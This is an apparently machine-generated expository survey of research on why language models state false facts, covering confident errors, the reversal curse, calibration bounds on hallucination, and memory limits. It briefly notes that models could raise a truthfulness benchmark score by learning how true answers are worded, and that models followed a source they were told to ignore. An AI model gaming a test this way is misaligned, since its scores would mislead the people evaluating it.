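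Two checks suggest that ignorance and error despite knowledge are different. In the 2024 experiments, adding an instruction to be factual and precise corrected between 9 and 51 percent of errors on known facts, but only 1 to 3 percent of errors due to ignorance. *HACK* used steering, which pushes the model's internal activity towards the pattern it shows with right answers and adds no facts. Steering corrected 13 to 21 percent of errors on known facts and 5 to 7 percent of errors due to ignorance. Some errors classed as ignorance were probably corrected because six tries had failed to reveal everything the model knew.

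These results seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues. Both groups tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA. Simhi and colleagues found 15,829 questions that the model answered correctly six times out of six and 7,356 that it never answered correctly. An error rate of about 5 percent on the known questions would add about 825 errors, so ignorance would account for about nine in ten errors. In Kim and colleagues' test, which also included SimpleQA and the Gemma model, nearly two thirds of errors were semantic illusions.

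The difference probably comes mostly from how much evidence each group requires before it says a model knows a fact. Simhi and colleagues require the model to answer correctly six times out of six under one style of prompt, so a fact that it would produce only under another wording counts as unknown. Kim and colleagues require only one correct answer in hundreds of attempts. The strict rule will classify some poorly accessible knowledge as ignorance, and the lenient one will classify some lucky guesses as knowledge. The share of errors that are true inventions must lie between the two groups' estimates, but neither experiment can determine where.

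### Wrong and certain

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models show uncertainty when they give a wrong answer to a question they can otherwise answer correctly. Such uncertainty would help identify these errors. *HACK* includes the results in revised form.

Kim and colleagues call an answer confident if its wording expresses no doubt. Simhi and colleagues instead measure certainty in ways that a reader of the answer cannot see. They use the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy, which measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In *HACK*, between 9 and 43 percent of errors on known facts were on the certain side of the threshold, depending on the model, the questions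 and the measure.

When the researchers changed the style of the prompt, the high-certainty errors recurred much more often than the same number of randomly chosen errors, so their high scores were not just chance. With Mistral on Natural Questions, for example, the overlap between prompts was 41 percent for errors with a high first-token probability and 14 percent for the randomly chosen ones.

Post-training made high-confidence errors more common. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more. For the version trained to follow instructions, about a fifth had a probability of 0.9 or more. A program that withholds answers when the model seems unsure would let these confident errors through, even though the model had given the right answer six times out of six under another prompt.

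### Would larger models behave in the same way?

All of this evidence comes from models that were small by the standards of 2026. Simhi and colleagues repeated their certainty test on Gemma 2 27B and found levels similar to or slightly higher than those of the 9-billion-parameter version. Kim and colleagues found that the labels settled after a similar number of paraphrases with Gemma 3 27B and two Phi models, but they ran the fourteen methods only on the two smaller models.

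*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tests a wider range of models, thirteen in all, including some of the leading ones, on facts from Wikipedia. It distinguishes facts a model never stored from facts it stored but cannot recall. The leading models had stored nearly all the facts, so most of their remaining errors were failures of recall. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but couldn't produce directly. The gains were greatest for obscure facts and for questions that reversed the usual direction.

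If this holds more widely, a larger share of stronger models' errors should be ones they could correct themselves. Kim and colleagues told models to give only the answer, which left no room for visible reasoning. Telling them to think first might turn some of their confabulations into semantic illusions. But facts on Wikipedia, unlike Mia Holdner's birthday, are a favourable case because training text usually includes Wikipedia and other websites copy it.

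The questions in these experiments are also short and have one accepted answer, which makes it easy to mark hundreds of replies automatically. A made-up biography or list of references contains many claims, and someone would have to rephrase and mark each one separately.

### Two meanings of "confabulation"

"Confabulation" already had another meaning in this field when Kim and colleagues adopted it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, apply it to answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. They exclude answers that are consistently wrong because the training text was wrong. (Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.)

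The definitions agree when a model gives varying wrong answers and never the right one. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B what the protein STARD10 does. The protein carries lipids, but the model variously said that it inhibits a growth pathway, helps cells move, regulates gene recombination and promotes the breakdown of fats. If no paraphrase of the question produced the right answer or an admission of doubt, Kim and colleagues would also call this a confabulation.

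Their other example gives a different result. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answers "KRAS G12C" and sometimes wrongly answers "KRAS G12D". Farquhar and colleagues call this a confabulation because the answer changes even though the instructions stay the same. Under Kim and colleagues' test, the wrong answer would be a semantic illusion because the model can also give the right one.

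Holdner's birthday, 1 April, shows all the combinations:

| Answers when someone asks repeatedly | Kim and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "23 August", "2 May", "9 November", never right and never in doubt | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| "11 April" every time, from the misprint | Confabulation | Not a confabulation |
| "1 May" at first, then sometimes "1 April" | Semantic illusion | Confabulation |

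Both groups can appeal to the clinical meaning of "confabulation". Kim and colleagues adopt the idea that the speaker is filling a gap in memory, and they infer the gap when every rewording fails. Farquhar and colleagues identify an answer as a confabulation when the model could as easily have given a different one.

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* defines confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge, which leads to arbitrary or mutually inconsistent answers. This definition conflates lack of knowledge with inconsistency. The two often occur together, but a model that never learned Holdner's birthday can still answer "1 January" every time.

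The choice of definition affects how well a detector appears to work. A detector that looks for variation between answers will probably flag the scattered dates and the alternation between 1 April and 1 May, but it won't flag the misprint. It will then have caught every confabulation in the table by Farquhar and colleagues' definition. By Kim and colleagues' definition, it will have missed one of the two confabulations and wrongly flagged a semantic illusion.

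## Why does training on human writing not tie a model to the facts?

A chatbot can learn Mia Holdner's birthday only if someone writes it down, a developer collects the page, and training adjusts the model's parameters to predict it. The date can be lost at any of these steps.

### What people write

People write for many reasons besides stating facts. The music school's website gives Holdner's birthday because it is true, a friend might post a wrong one as a joke, and a notice that she turns sixty next month is out of date a few weeks later. In pretraining, the model learns to predict all of this text, whether or not it is true. If people write a false sentence often enough, a model that predicts human writing well will write it too.

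*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for this problem with 817 questions written to provoke imitative falsehoods. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis and that coughing can help stop a heart attack. It also answered that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics, and that a reasonable defence against a suspected vampire is to invite him in and stake him. The last two answers come from fiction and are false only when given in response to questions about real life.

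Larger models generally gave fewer truthful answers. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The best combination of model and prompt answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. These figures count "No comment" as truthful. Only 21 percent of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87 percent of the person's.

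These low scores partly reflect how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. For just over half of the test, they had discarded questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, so odd wording might have caused some of its errors on the rest. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. These results are fairly good evidence that the models were mostly repeating misconceptions. Arithmetic errors are different. GPT-3 gave 1241 × 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643, and a model that had learned more from its training text would be less likely to make that mistake.

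Lin and colleagues expected further training to help more than size, and developers have since put great effort into post-training. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, note that recent models approach the human score on a 2025 version of the test that offers one true and one false answer, but these scores are hard to interpret. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to label answers as true or false using six surface features, such as length and the number of negations. It was right 68.9 percent of the time without access to the questions, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Negation helped most, because the right answer to a question about a myth is often a denial. A model could therefore score higher by learning how true answers in this test tend to be worded.

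Even a real improvement on famous myths may not carry over to obscure errors. Many people have written pages debunking the belief about knuckles, but nobody has written one about the misprint in Holdner's concert programme. Removing every false sentence from the training text would prevent a model from learning the misprint, but mathematicians have shown that the model could still invent other dates.

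### Losing the source

A reader who finds 11 April in the programme and 1 April on the school's website can judge which is more likely to be right. Standard pretraining often removes the information a model would need to make that judgment. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, point out that people adjust their reading to the source, while models process every document as an equivalent sample. Models process a meme joking that "Tim doesn't cook anymore" the same way as a biography of Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive at the time.

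Gao and colleagues put each document's web domain in front of its text for the first 90 percent of pretraining, then left the domains out for the last 10 percent so that the finished model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of one trained normally on 240 billion. Its accuracy also depended on the source named in the prompt. With the address of a trivia website at the start of the prompt, it got 60.9 percent of a set of common-sense questions right, compared with 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board.

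So the model had learned that different sites contain different kinds of writing, but it is much less clear whether it had learned which sites to believe. The researchers scrambled the addresses into codes, found that the labels still helped, and concluded that a label mainly serves to group documents from the same source. On TruthfulQA, the labels raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5, but training normally on 50 percent more text raised it to 37.8. Each figure comes from a single training run.

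Other kinds of label have had mixed results. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compares web addresses with quality scores and topic labels, and finds that only the addresses sped up pretraining. *Beyond URLs* (2025) finds that quality scores can also help if they are fine-grained enough, but that combining them with addresses does not help further. Both papers measure how quickly a model learns, which does not show what it would do when a good source and a bad one disagree.

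Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closer to testing that. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model on statements linking the two, for example that "xyz" stood for Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings. One string marked statements that agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, and the other marked statements that contradicted them. The researchers then trained the model on new aliases, where only the strings indicated which statements were reliable. The model learned more from statements with the reliable string, although the training data never explained what either string meant.

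This suggests that ordinary training can teach a model to discount a bad source if the source is labelled and other data show how far to trust it. But the effect was small, and the model still absorbed some of the false statements. A concert programme with no label gives the model even less evidence of how reliable it is.

Models can also misuse a source that they have been told to distrust. For *The SMeL Test* (2025), researchers put two labeled sources in the prompt, told the models to ignore the unreliable one, and asked for a summary. With one text attributed to Encyclopaedia Britannica and the other to Reddit, a discussion site, the Reddit text still influenced between 57 and 68 percent of the summaries by four models from OpenAI and Google. (Another language model did the judging.)

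### Learning a fact in one direction

Suppose the school's website survives all this, and the model trains on the sentence "Mia Holdner was born on 1 April". Training makes "1 April" more likely after Holdner's name, but it doesn't necessarily make "Mia Holdner" more likely after "The piano teacher born on 1 April is", even though both sentences describe the same fact.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed how large this gap can be. They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the description before the name. GPT-3 then produced the right name 96.7 percent of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1 percent of the time when given the name. Berglund and colleagues also found that, for facts GPT-3 had learned with the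 name first, the correct name was no more likely than a random one when the model was given the description.

A similar gap appears with real people. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time. Given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts was enough. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. A model can easily reverse a sentence that is in its prompt, so the failure is not one of logic.

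More text does not automatically solve this. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, explain that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens because of Zipf's law, by which a few items occur very often and most occur rarely, so a rare fact may never appear in the other order. Their remedy was to train on every text twice, the second time with the words reversed but names left intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) describes another remedy. Researchers paired names at random as husbands and wives and trained a model only on who each woman's husband was. Its accuracy stayed at zero when it was asked who each man's wife was. When they added statements such as "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which contain no information about who the husband is, accuracy rose to nearly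 50 percent.

The gap is much smaller in newer models, at least for well-documented facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, GPT-5 answered 82.9 percent of questions correctly in the order used by Wikipedia and 74 percent in reverse. These figures count only facts the model had stored, and it answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, the models did no worse in reverse, so they had apparently learned the connection both ways but had trouble producing the answer in the reverse order. However, facts on Wikipedia often appear on other pages in other orders, whereas Berglund and colleagues made sure that their facts appeared in only one order.

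### A false reference made of real parts

Since a network keeps no separate record of each article, training on one also changes its predictions about similar ones. This lets a model learn which subjects a journal covers without memorising every article in it, but it can also lead the model to combine details from different papers.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot without web access for a journal article showing that larger language models can be less truthful. It replies with this reference, made up here as an illustration:

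Lin, S., Hilton, J. and Evans, O. (2022). "Scale and Truthfulness in Large Language Models." *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 74, 1127–1163.

The authors are real, and they are the obvious people to name, since they wrote TruthfulQA. Once the model has written "Lin", the other two names are very likely to follow. The year fits too, because TruthfulQA appeared in conference proceedings in 2022. But the student wanted a journal article, so the model continues with a title that fits the question and a journal that publishes this kind of work. Volume 74 of that journal came out in 2022, and the page numbers fit an article of ordinary length.

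Every part of the reference has support somewhere in the training text, but the combination has none. If we divide the reference into six parts, and the model has an even chance of writing each one after the parts before it, the model will write this exact reference about once in 64 attempts (0.5⁶). Most of the other attempts would produce references with a different title or journal, and many of those would also be false. The model doesn't have to check at any step that the whole reference exists.

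That also makes the result hard to catch. A student who looks up the authors and the journal will find that the authors work on the subject and that the volume is right for the year. Only a search for the article itself will fail. A model can make the same kind of error in a biography by giving Holdner another pianist's conservatory, prizes and teacher.

### Can text connect words to things?

Some philosophers and linguists see a more basic problem than errors and missing labels. They question whether a model's words can be about anything if it learns only from text.

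The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in a 1990 paper of that name. His example was someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more words, and the learner would never find out what any of them meant. Harnad concluded that some words have to connect to things through the senses. Someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes can then learn "zebra" from a description. He was building on John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which Šekrst also discusses. Searle argued that a program could follow rules for handling Chinese characters well enough to pass for a Chinese speaker without understanding any of them.

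Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer in one person's place. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, its replies are useless because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to communicate, so they argue that a system that gets only the words cannot learn it.

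A current chatbot would probably give sensible advice about the bear, because people have written a lot about bears. This weakens the story as a prediction of what text-trained systems can do, but it does not refute the argument, which is about whether the advice means anything to the system giving it.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière replied in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) by separating several things that people call grounding. They took the central one to be reference, meaning that a state inside a system is about some particular thing. On the theory of meaning they favour, the state must carry information about the thing, and it must have the function of doing so because of how the system developed. Holdner's birth led to an entry in a register, then to a line on the school's website, and then to a small change in the model's parameters. This chain could satisfy the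 first requirement. For the second, they pointed to post-training. If people reward answers partly for being right about the world, some internal states may persist because they track the world, and not just because they help to predict text. They argued that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

Mollo and Millière's argument directly opposes Mallory's view that chatbots lack the right causal links, and it rests on a contested theory. If they are right, a model's words are connected to things, but its claims can still be false. Suppose a chatbot wrongly says that Mia Holdner was born on 23 August. If "Mia Holdner" referred to nobody, there would be no birthday for the chatbot to get wrong. A fabrication must therefore lack something other than reference.

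### Maps and truth directions

Experiments provide evidence that models learn more about the world than the octopus story suggests. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave the names of places to Meta's Llama 2 models and recorded the models' internal activity. They then trained a probe, a simple program, to estimate each place's latitude and longitude from that activity. The probe also gave reasonable estimates for places it had not been trained on. Similar probes could estimate when historical figures lived and when works of art appeared.

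Text can teach a model some geography because people write that one town is an hour's drive from another, or that a river runs through both, and enough such remarks fix the rough position of each place. Researchers supply the coordinates when they train a probe, so the probe does not by itself show that the model uses this information. But a simple probe could not recover the positions so well unless the information were in the model's activity.

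In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark similarly looked for truth inside models. They gave models simple statements, such as that a certain city is in a certain country, and found that internal activity differed along a consistent direction between true and false statements. A probe trained on one subject often worked on another. Shifting the activity along this direction could also make a model treat a false statement as true, which suggests that the model was using the direction.

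*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) examines ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and concludes that their representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. One of its four test collections was TruthfulQA, and Namjoo and colleagues later found that many of its answers can be guessed from negation alone. A probe that appears to detect truth in a model's activity could therefore be partly detecting style.

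Even if the maps and truth directions are real, they help with some facts much more than others. Thousands of texts bear on where Paris is. They mention its distance from London, the trains to Lyon and the river that runs through it, so a page that put Paris in Spain would conflict with all the rest. Holdner's town, instrument and pupils, by contrast, do not depend on her birthday. A direction that separates true statements from false ones doesn't help here either, because "born on 1 April" and "born on 23 August" fit equally well with everything else the model has learned about her.

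*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found a milder version of this difference in the models it tested. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least-read fifth. Without reasoning first, it could recall 84.6 percent of the stored facts from the most-read pages but only 63.3 percent of those from the least-read pages.

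A better map might even make the problem with the student's reference worse. The model would get better at choosing authors who plausibly write together and a journal that would publish them, but the map still would not show whether they had written the article.

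## Why would a model trained only on true text still invent?

If a developer removed every false sentence from a model's training text, including the misprint in Mia Holdner's concert programme, the remaining text would still leave many questions unanswered. The model could invent answers to them, though it wouldn't have to. As OpenAI points out, a program that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that copies random passages from its error-free training text. A perfect predictor, which gives each text exactly the probability it has in human writing, would make none either, but training one would take an impractical amount of data.

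Kalai and colleagues' proof about invention covers only models whose probabilities are calibrated to the kind of true text they learned from. Nobody can prove that every language model invents.

### Using a model as a judge

A language model gives a probability to any text, so it can also classify texts as valid or as errors, depending on whether their probability is above a chosen threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that if a calibrated model classifies texts badly in this way, it must also generate errors.

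Suppose the only possible texts are sentences like "Mia Holdner was born on 1 April", each giving a birthday for one of the 1,000 residents of Holdner's town. Ignoring leap years, 1,000 of these sentences are true and 364,000 are false. Each resident is equally likely to be named. A model has the list of residents, but its training text gave the birthdays of only 800. It assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to each of the 800 true sentences it learned. It has no information about the other 200 birthdays, so it divides each of those residents' 1/1,000 evenly among 365 dates, which gives each sentence a probability of 1/365,000.

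Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at one divided by the number of false sentences, here 1/364,000. The judge therefore accepts the 800 sentences that the model learned and rejects everything else. They test it on an equal mix of true sentences and randomly chosen false ones. It rejects all the false sentences but also a fifth of the true ones, so it is wrong on 10 percent of the test. When the model writes, a fifth of its sentences are about the 200 unknown residents, and nearly all of those give a wrong date. Its error rate is 19.9 percent, about twice the judge's.

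Their Theorem 1 extends this to any language model and any error-free training text:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- err is the probability that the model writes a text from E.
- err_iiv is the judge's error rate on the half-and-half test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- δ is the model's miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the share of real text that those same texts make up.

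In the town, the 800 sentences make up 80 percent of the real text, and the model gives them 80 percent of its probability, so δ is zero. The bound is 0.2 − 1,000/364,000, or 19.7 percent, just below the true figure.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose first that the judge accepts a false text. That text has weight 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Now suppose that the judge rejects some true texts. True texts make up half the test, so the share of real text that falls below the threshold is twice the weight of the rejected texts. A calibrated model must have the same share of its own output below the threshold. True texts can fill only a small part of that share, at most |V|/|E|, because there are only |V| of them and each one below the threshold has probability at most 1/|E|. Errors must fill the rest.

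This argument doesn't depend on how the model works inside or on whether it writes one token at a time, but it requires errors to greatly outnumber valid texts. With true-or-false questions, |V|/|E| is about 1 and the bound becomes useless, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple choice.

### Why training favours the model that guesses

A more cautious model could avoid most of these errors. If it gave 99 percent of its probability to the 800 sentences it learned and 1 percent to sentences about the other residents, it would write a false sentence only about once in a hundred tries. The theorem allows this because δ is now 0.19, the gap between 99 percent and 80 percent.

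But the cautious model, which is wrong 1 percent of the time, is worse at prediction than the model that guesses, which is wrong 20 percent of the time. Averaged over all 1,000 true sentences, its pretraining error (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave) is 8.52, against 8.09 for the model that guesses. Caution lowers this error slightly on the 800 familiar sentences but raises it much more on the other 200.

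The same thing happens in general. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) multiply every probability above the threshold by a number slightly different from 1, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. They show that the rate at which this changes the average error is exactly δ, up to its sign. So if δ isn't zero, a small adjustment in one direction improves the predictions. Training that has found a minimum has already made that adjustment, provided the model is flexible enough to make it.

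One weak point is that the average has to cover all the text the model might encounter, including the 200 sentences missing from its training sample. A model that memorised its sample could score very well on that sample and still be badly calibrated, so whether real models are calibrated has to be tested. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that uses rewards. These results support the assumption of calibration for pretrained models, at least on multiple choice, but undermine it for the assistants that people use.

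### Estimating what the model has not seen

The town example was easy because we knew 200 birthdays were missing. Nobody knows how much is missing from a real training corpus, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much a sample leaves out.

Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 12 of them are the only bird of their species on her list. Turing's estimate is that the next bird has about a 12 percent chance of belonging to a species not yet on her list. This is because any of the 100 birds could have been the last one recorded, and it would have added a new species only if no other bird on the list shared its species, which is true of 12 of the 100.

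Kalai and colleagues use the same idea for facts that follow no pattern. They assume that each question has one right answer, picked at random from the possible ones, and that knowing the answer to one question gives no help with another. The training text sometimes gives the answer and sometimes says "I don't know", which also counts as valid. Users ask questions in the same proportions as the training text covers them. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. Their Theorem 3 then gives, with a probability of at least 99 percent:

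err ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 is there because each question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". The long term allows for chance variation in which facts the training text included.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the bound by saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is slightly lower. With 100 million training examples, it subtracts 2/364, or 0.5 percentage points, for wrong dates and (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000, or 1.5 points, for chance. A perfectly calibrated model should therefore get at least 18 percent of birthdays wrong.

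The supplement by Kalai and colleagues also describes a calibrated program that nearly achieves this minimum. It memorises every answer in the training text. When it has no answer, it says "I don't know" as often as the text would, and otherwise picks a date at random. For birthdays, its error rate is at most sr − sr/365 + 13/√N. With a singleton rate of 20 percent, the two limits are:

| Training examples | Least possible error rate (δ = 0) | Most that the memorising program needs |
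|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With only 10,000 examples, the first limit falls below zero and guarantees nothing.

It is easy to read the theorem as saying that models invent the facts they saw once. The memorising program gets all of those right. If Holdner's birthday appears only on the school's website, this program will give it correctly every time, and its errors will all concern people whose birthdays never appeared. The facts seen once matter because their number indicates how many facts are missing. (A real model may also fail to learn a date from a single page, which would add errors.)

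If the training text never answers a question, the right answer can't have influenced the model. In their proof, Kalai and colleagues therefore treat all such answers as if they were drawn at random after training. No judge can be expected to do better than chance on them, whatever the training method.

The memorising program also shows why adding admissions of ignorance to the training text isn't enough. Suppose nine in ten texts about a resident's birthday would give the date and the tenth would say that nobody knows it. A calibrated model that had seen none of these texts would still give a date nine times in ten, because it copies how often the writers knew the answer, even though it never learned what they knew.

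National capitals, by contrast, each appear many times in the training text. Their singleton rate is zero, so the lower bound on errors is zero, and the memorising program would make almost none. Models do rarely get capitals wrong. But if people ask a chatbot about obscure residents more often than the training text mentions them, its error rate could be well above the singleton rate.

### An experiment with films and biographies

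To test this relationship, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, made training sets in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. Kalai and colleagues cite the results as largely confirming their theory. (Miao and Kearns identify their reviewers only by initials and institution, but these match Kalai and his co-author Santosh Vempala.)

They first used bigram models, simple programs that choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As the share of facts that appeared once in the training data rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0 to about 50 percent.

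This is good evidence that the two rise together, but it doesn't confirm the size of the bound, because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose. Miao and Kearns say that they used the inequality as a guide and did not check it strictly. Also, when a bigram model generates the director, the actor is no longer in its context, so it can easily join halves of two true facts. Some of its errors may come from this short context and have little to do with missing facts.

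Miao and Kearns then trained four older transformer models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, the models learned faster and made up less when fewer facts appeared only once. To raise miscalibration, they repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times near the end of training. In the smallest T5 model, false statements fell by about 40 percent while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. The theory allows for this, since a larger δ lowers the minimum error rate.

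Repeating examples late in training made the problem worse in GPT-2, which is closer in design to current chatbots. Repeating them early helped, but only by 8 to 10 percent. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model trained this way may keep returning to the repeated facts.

### The trouble with references

Invented references to books and articles are among the best-known fabrications, though references should be an easy case. Researchers want people to notice their work, so an article's title tends to appear on its author's web page and CV, on publication servers, in announcements of talks, and in other articles. Few titles should therefore be singletons, appearing only once in the training data.

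Kalai and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum for errors, but something other than rarity has to explain any errors above that minimum. They suggest that a network may represent publications poorly.

The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from only the previous two, illustrate poor representation. Such a model should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so if the two sentences are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, no matter how much text it trains on. Each sentence has only one right and one wrong ending here, so this result follows from the theorem for multiple choice, which holds whether or not the model is calibrated.

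Counting letters is a more recent example. A model may receive "DEEPSEEK" as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of the letters are not separate tokens. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds, but DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the error came from the model, not from missing data.

Poor representation is a reasonable explanation for false references, though Kalai and colleagues do not test it. It fits the false reference to Lin, Hilton and Evans, in which every part was familiar and only the combination was wrong. But references may also be a harder case than they suppose. A title may appear on many pages while the volume and page numbers appear on few. The student who asked for the reference also wanted an article with a particular finding, rather than the details of a known article, and such an article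 may not have existed.

### When memory runs short

A model might also have seen every fact it needs but lack the room to store them all. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, isolate this case by assuming a closed world, in which the model has seen all the true facts and should reject every other claim. The singleton argument doesn't apply here, because no facts are missing from the training data.

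A doorman has to recognise 1,000 guests among a million people, but his notebook is too small for full descriptions. If he notes a few features of each guest and admits anyone who matches, all the guests get in, along with some strangers who share those features. To admit every guest and only a fraction q of the strangers, he needs at least about log₂(1/q) bits of notes per guest. With 10 bits per guest, he admits one stranger in 1,024, which is nearly a thousand people, while with 20 bits he admits about one stranger in total.

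Guo and Li's model is in the doorman's position. It gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the claim is true. Its penalty for a score of x is −ln x if the claim is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false. One might expect a model with too little memory to give middling scores to claims it can't place. They prove that, when true claims are a tiny share of all plausible ones, the best strategy is quite different:

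- Every true claim gets the same high score.
- Most false claims get a score of 0.
- The remaining false claims, a fraction q, get the same high score as the true ones.

Here q depends only on the available memory. With b bits per fact, q is 1 in 2ᵇ. The accepted falsehoods have exactly the same score as the facts, so no cut-off can remove the falsehoods without also removing the facts.

This strategy is best only for that particular penalty. If the model only has to answer yes or no, it can forget some facts instead. By Guo and Li's formula, a model that is allowed to reject half of the true facts can get by with about 4 bits per fact instead of 10 while accepting only one in 1,024 falsehoods. But forgetting can't eliminate these false acceptances. As the number of possible falsehoods grows without limit, the model would need either unlimited memory or a rule of rejecting everything.

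Guo and Li trained very small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As the theory predicted, the models gave some false strings high scores, but the scores formed a tail rather than a single sharp peak. The models used about 12 percent more information than the theoretical minimum for the error rates they reached. Guo and Li also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, on 10,000 book numbers (ISBNs) or random 13-digit numbers. This model used 14 to 22 percent more information than the minimum. Pretraining made it learn faster but did not noticeably improve the trade-off between memory and errors.

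It is less certain that large models run short in this way. Guo and Li argue that the room for random facts can be far smaller than a model's size suggests, because training discourages pure memorising and because grammar and reasoning compete for the same parameters. But the leading models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts in the test. Models may still lack room for much more obscure facts, such as ISBNs or the birthdays of piano teachers. The theorem also covers only how a model judges claims, not how often it would write the falsehoods it accepts, and ordinary pretraining doesn't supply false claims labelled as false.

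### Is fabrication inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) go much further in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, arguing that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design or training data. They define hallucination as any failure to reproduce the one correct output for an input.

Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. They list all the models of some kind and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question. If they instead define the correct answer to each question to differ from the answers of all the models up to that point on the list, every model is wrong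 about infinitely many questions.

The argument is valid, but it has little to do with birthdays. Xu and colleagues define the truth so that it contradicts the models, which is not how Holdner's birthday was determined. They also count it as a hallucination when a model lacks the computing power for a task, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet when n is large. Their proof assumes that the model learns only from questions paired with correct answers, and they accept that it does not apply to a model that can consult a database or a search engine.

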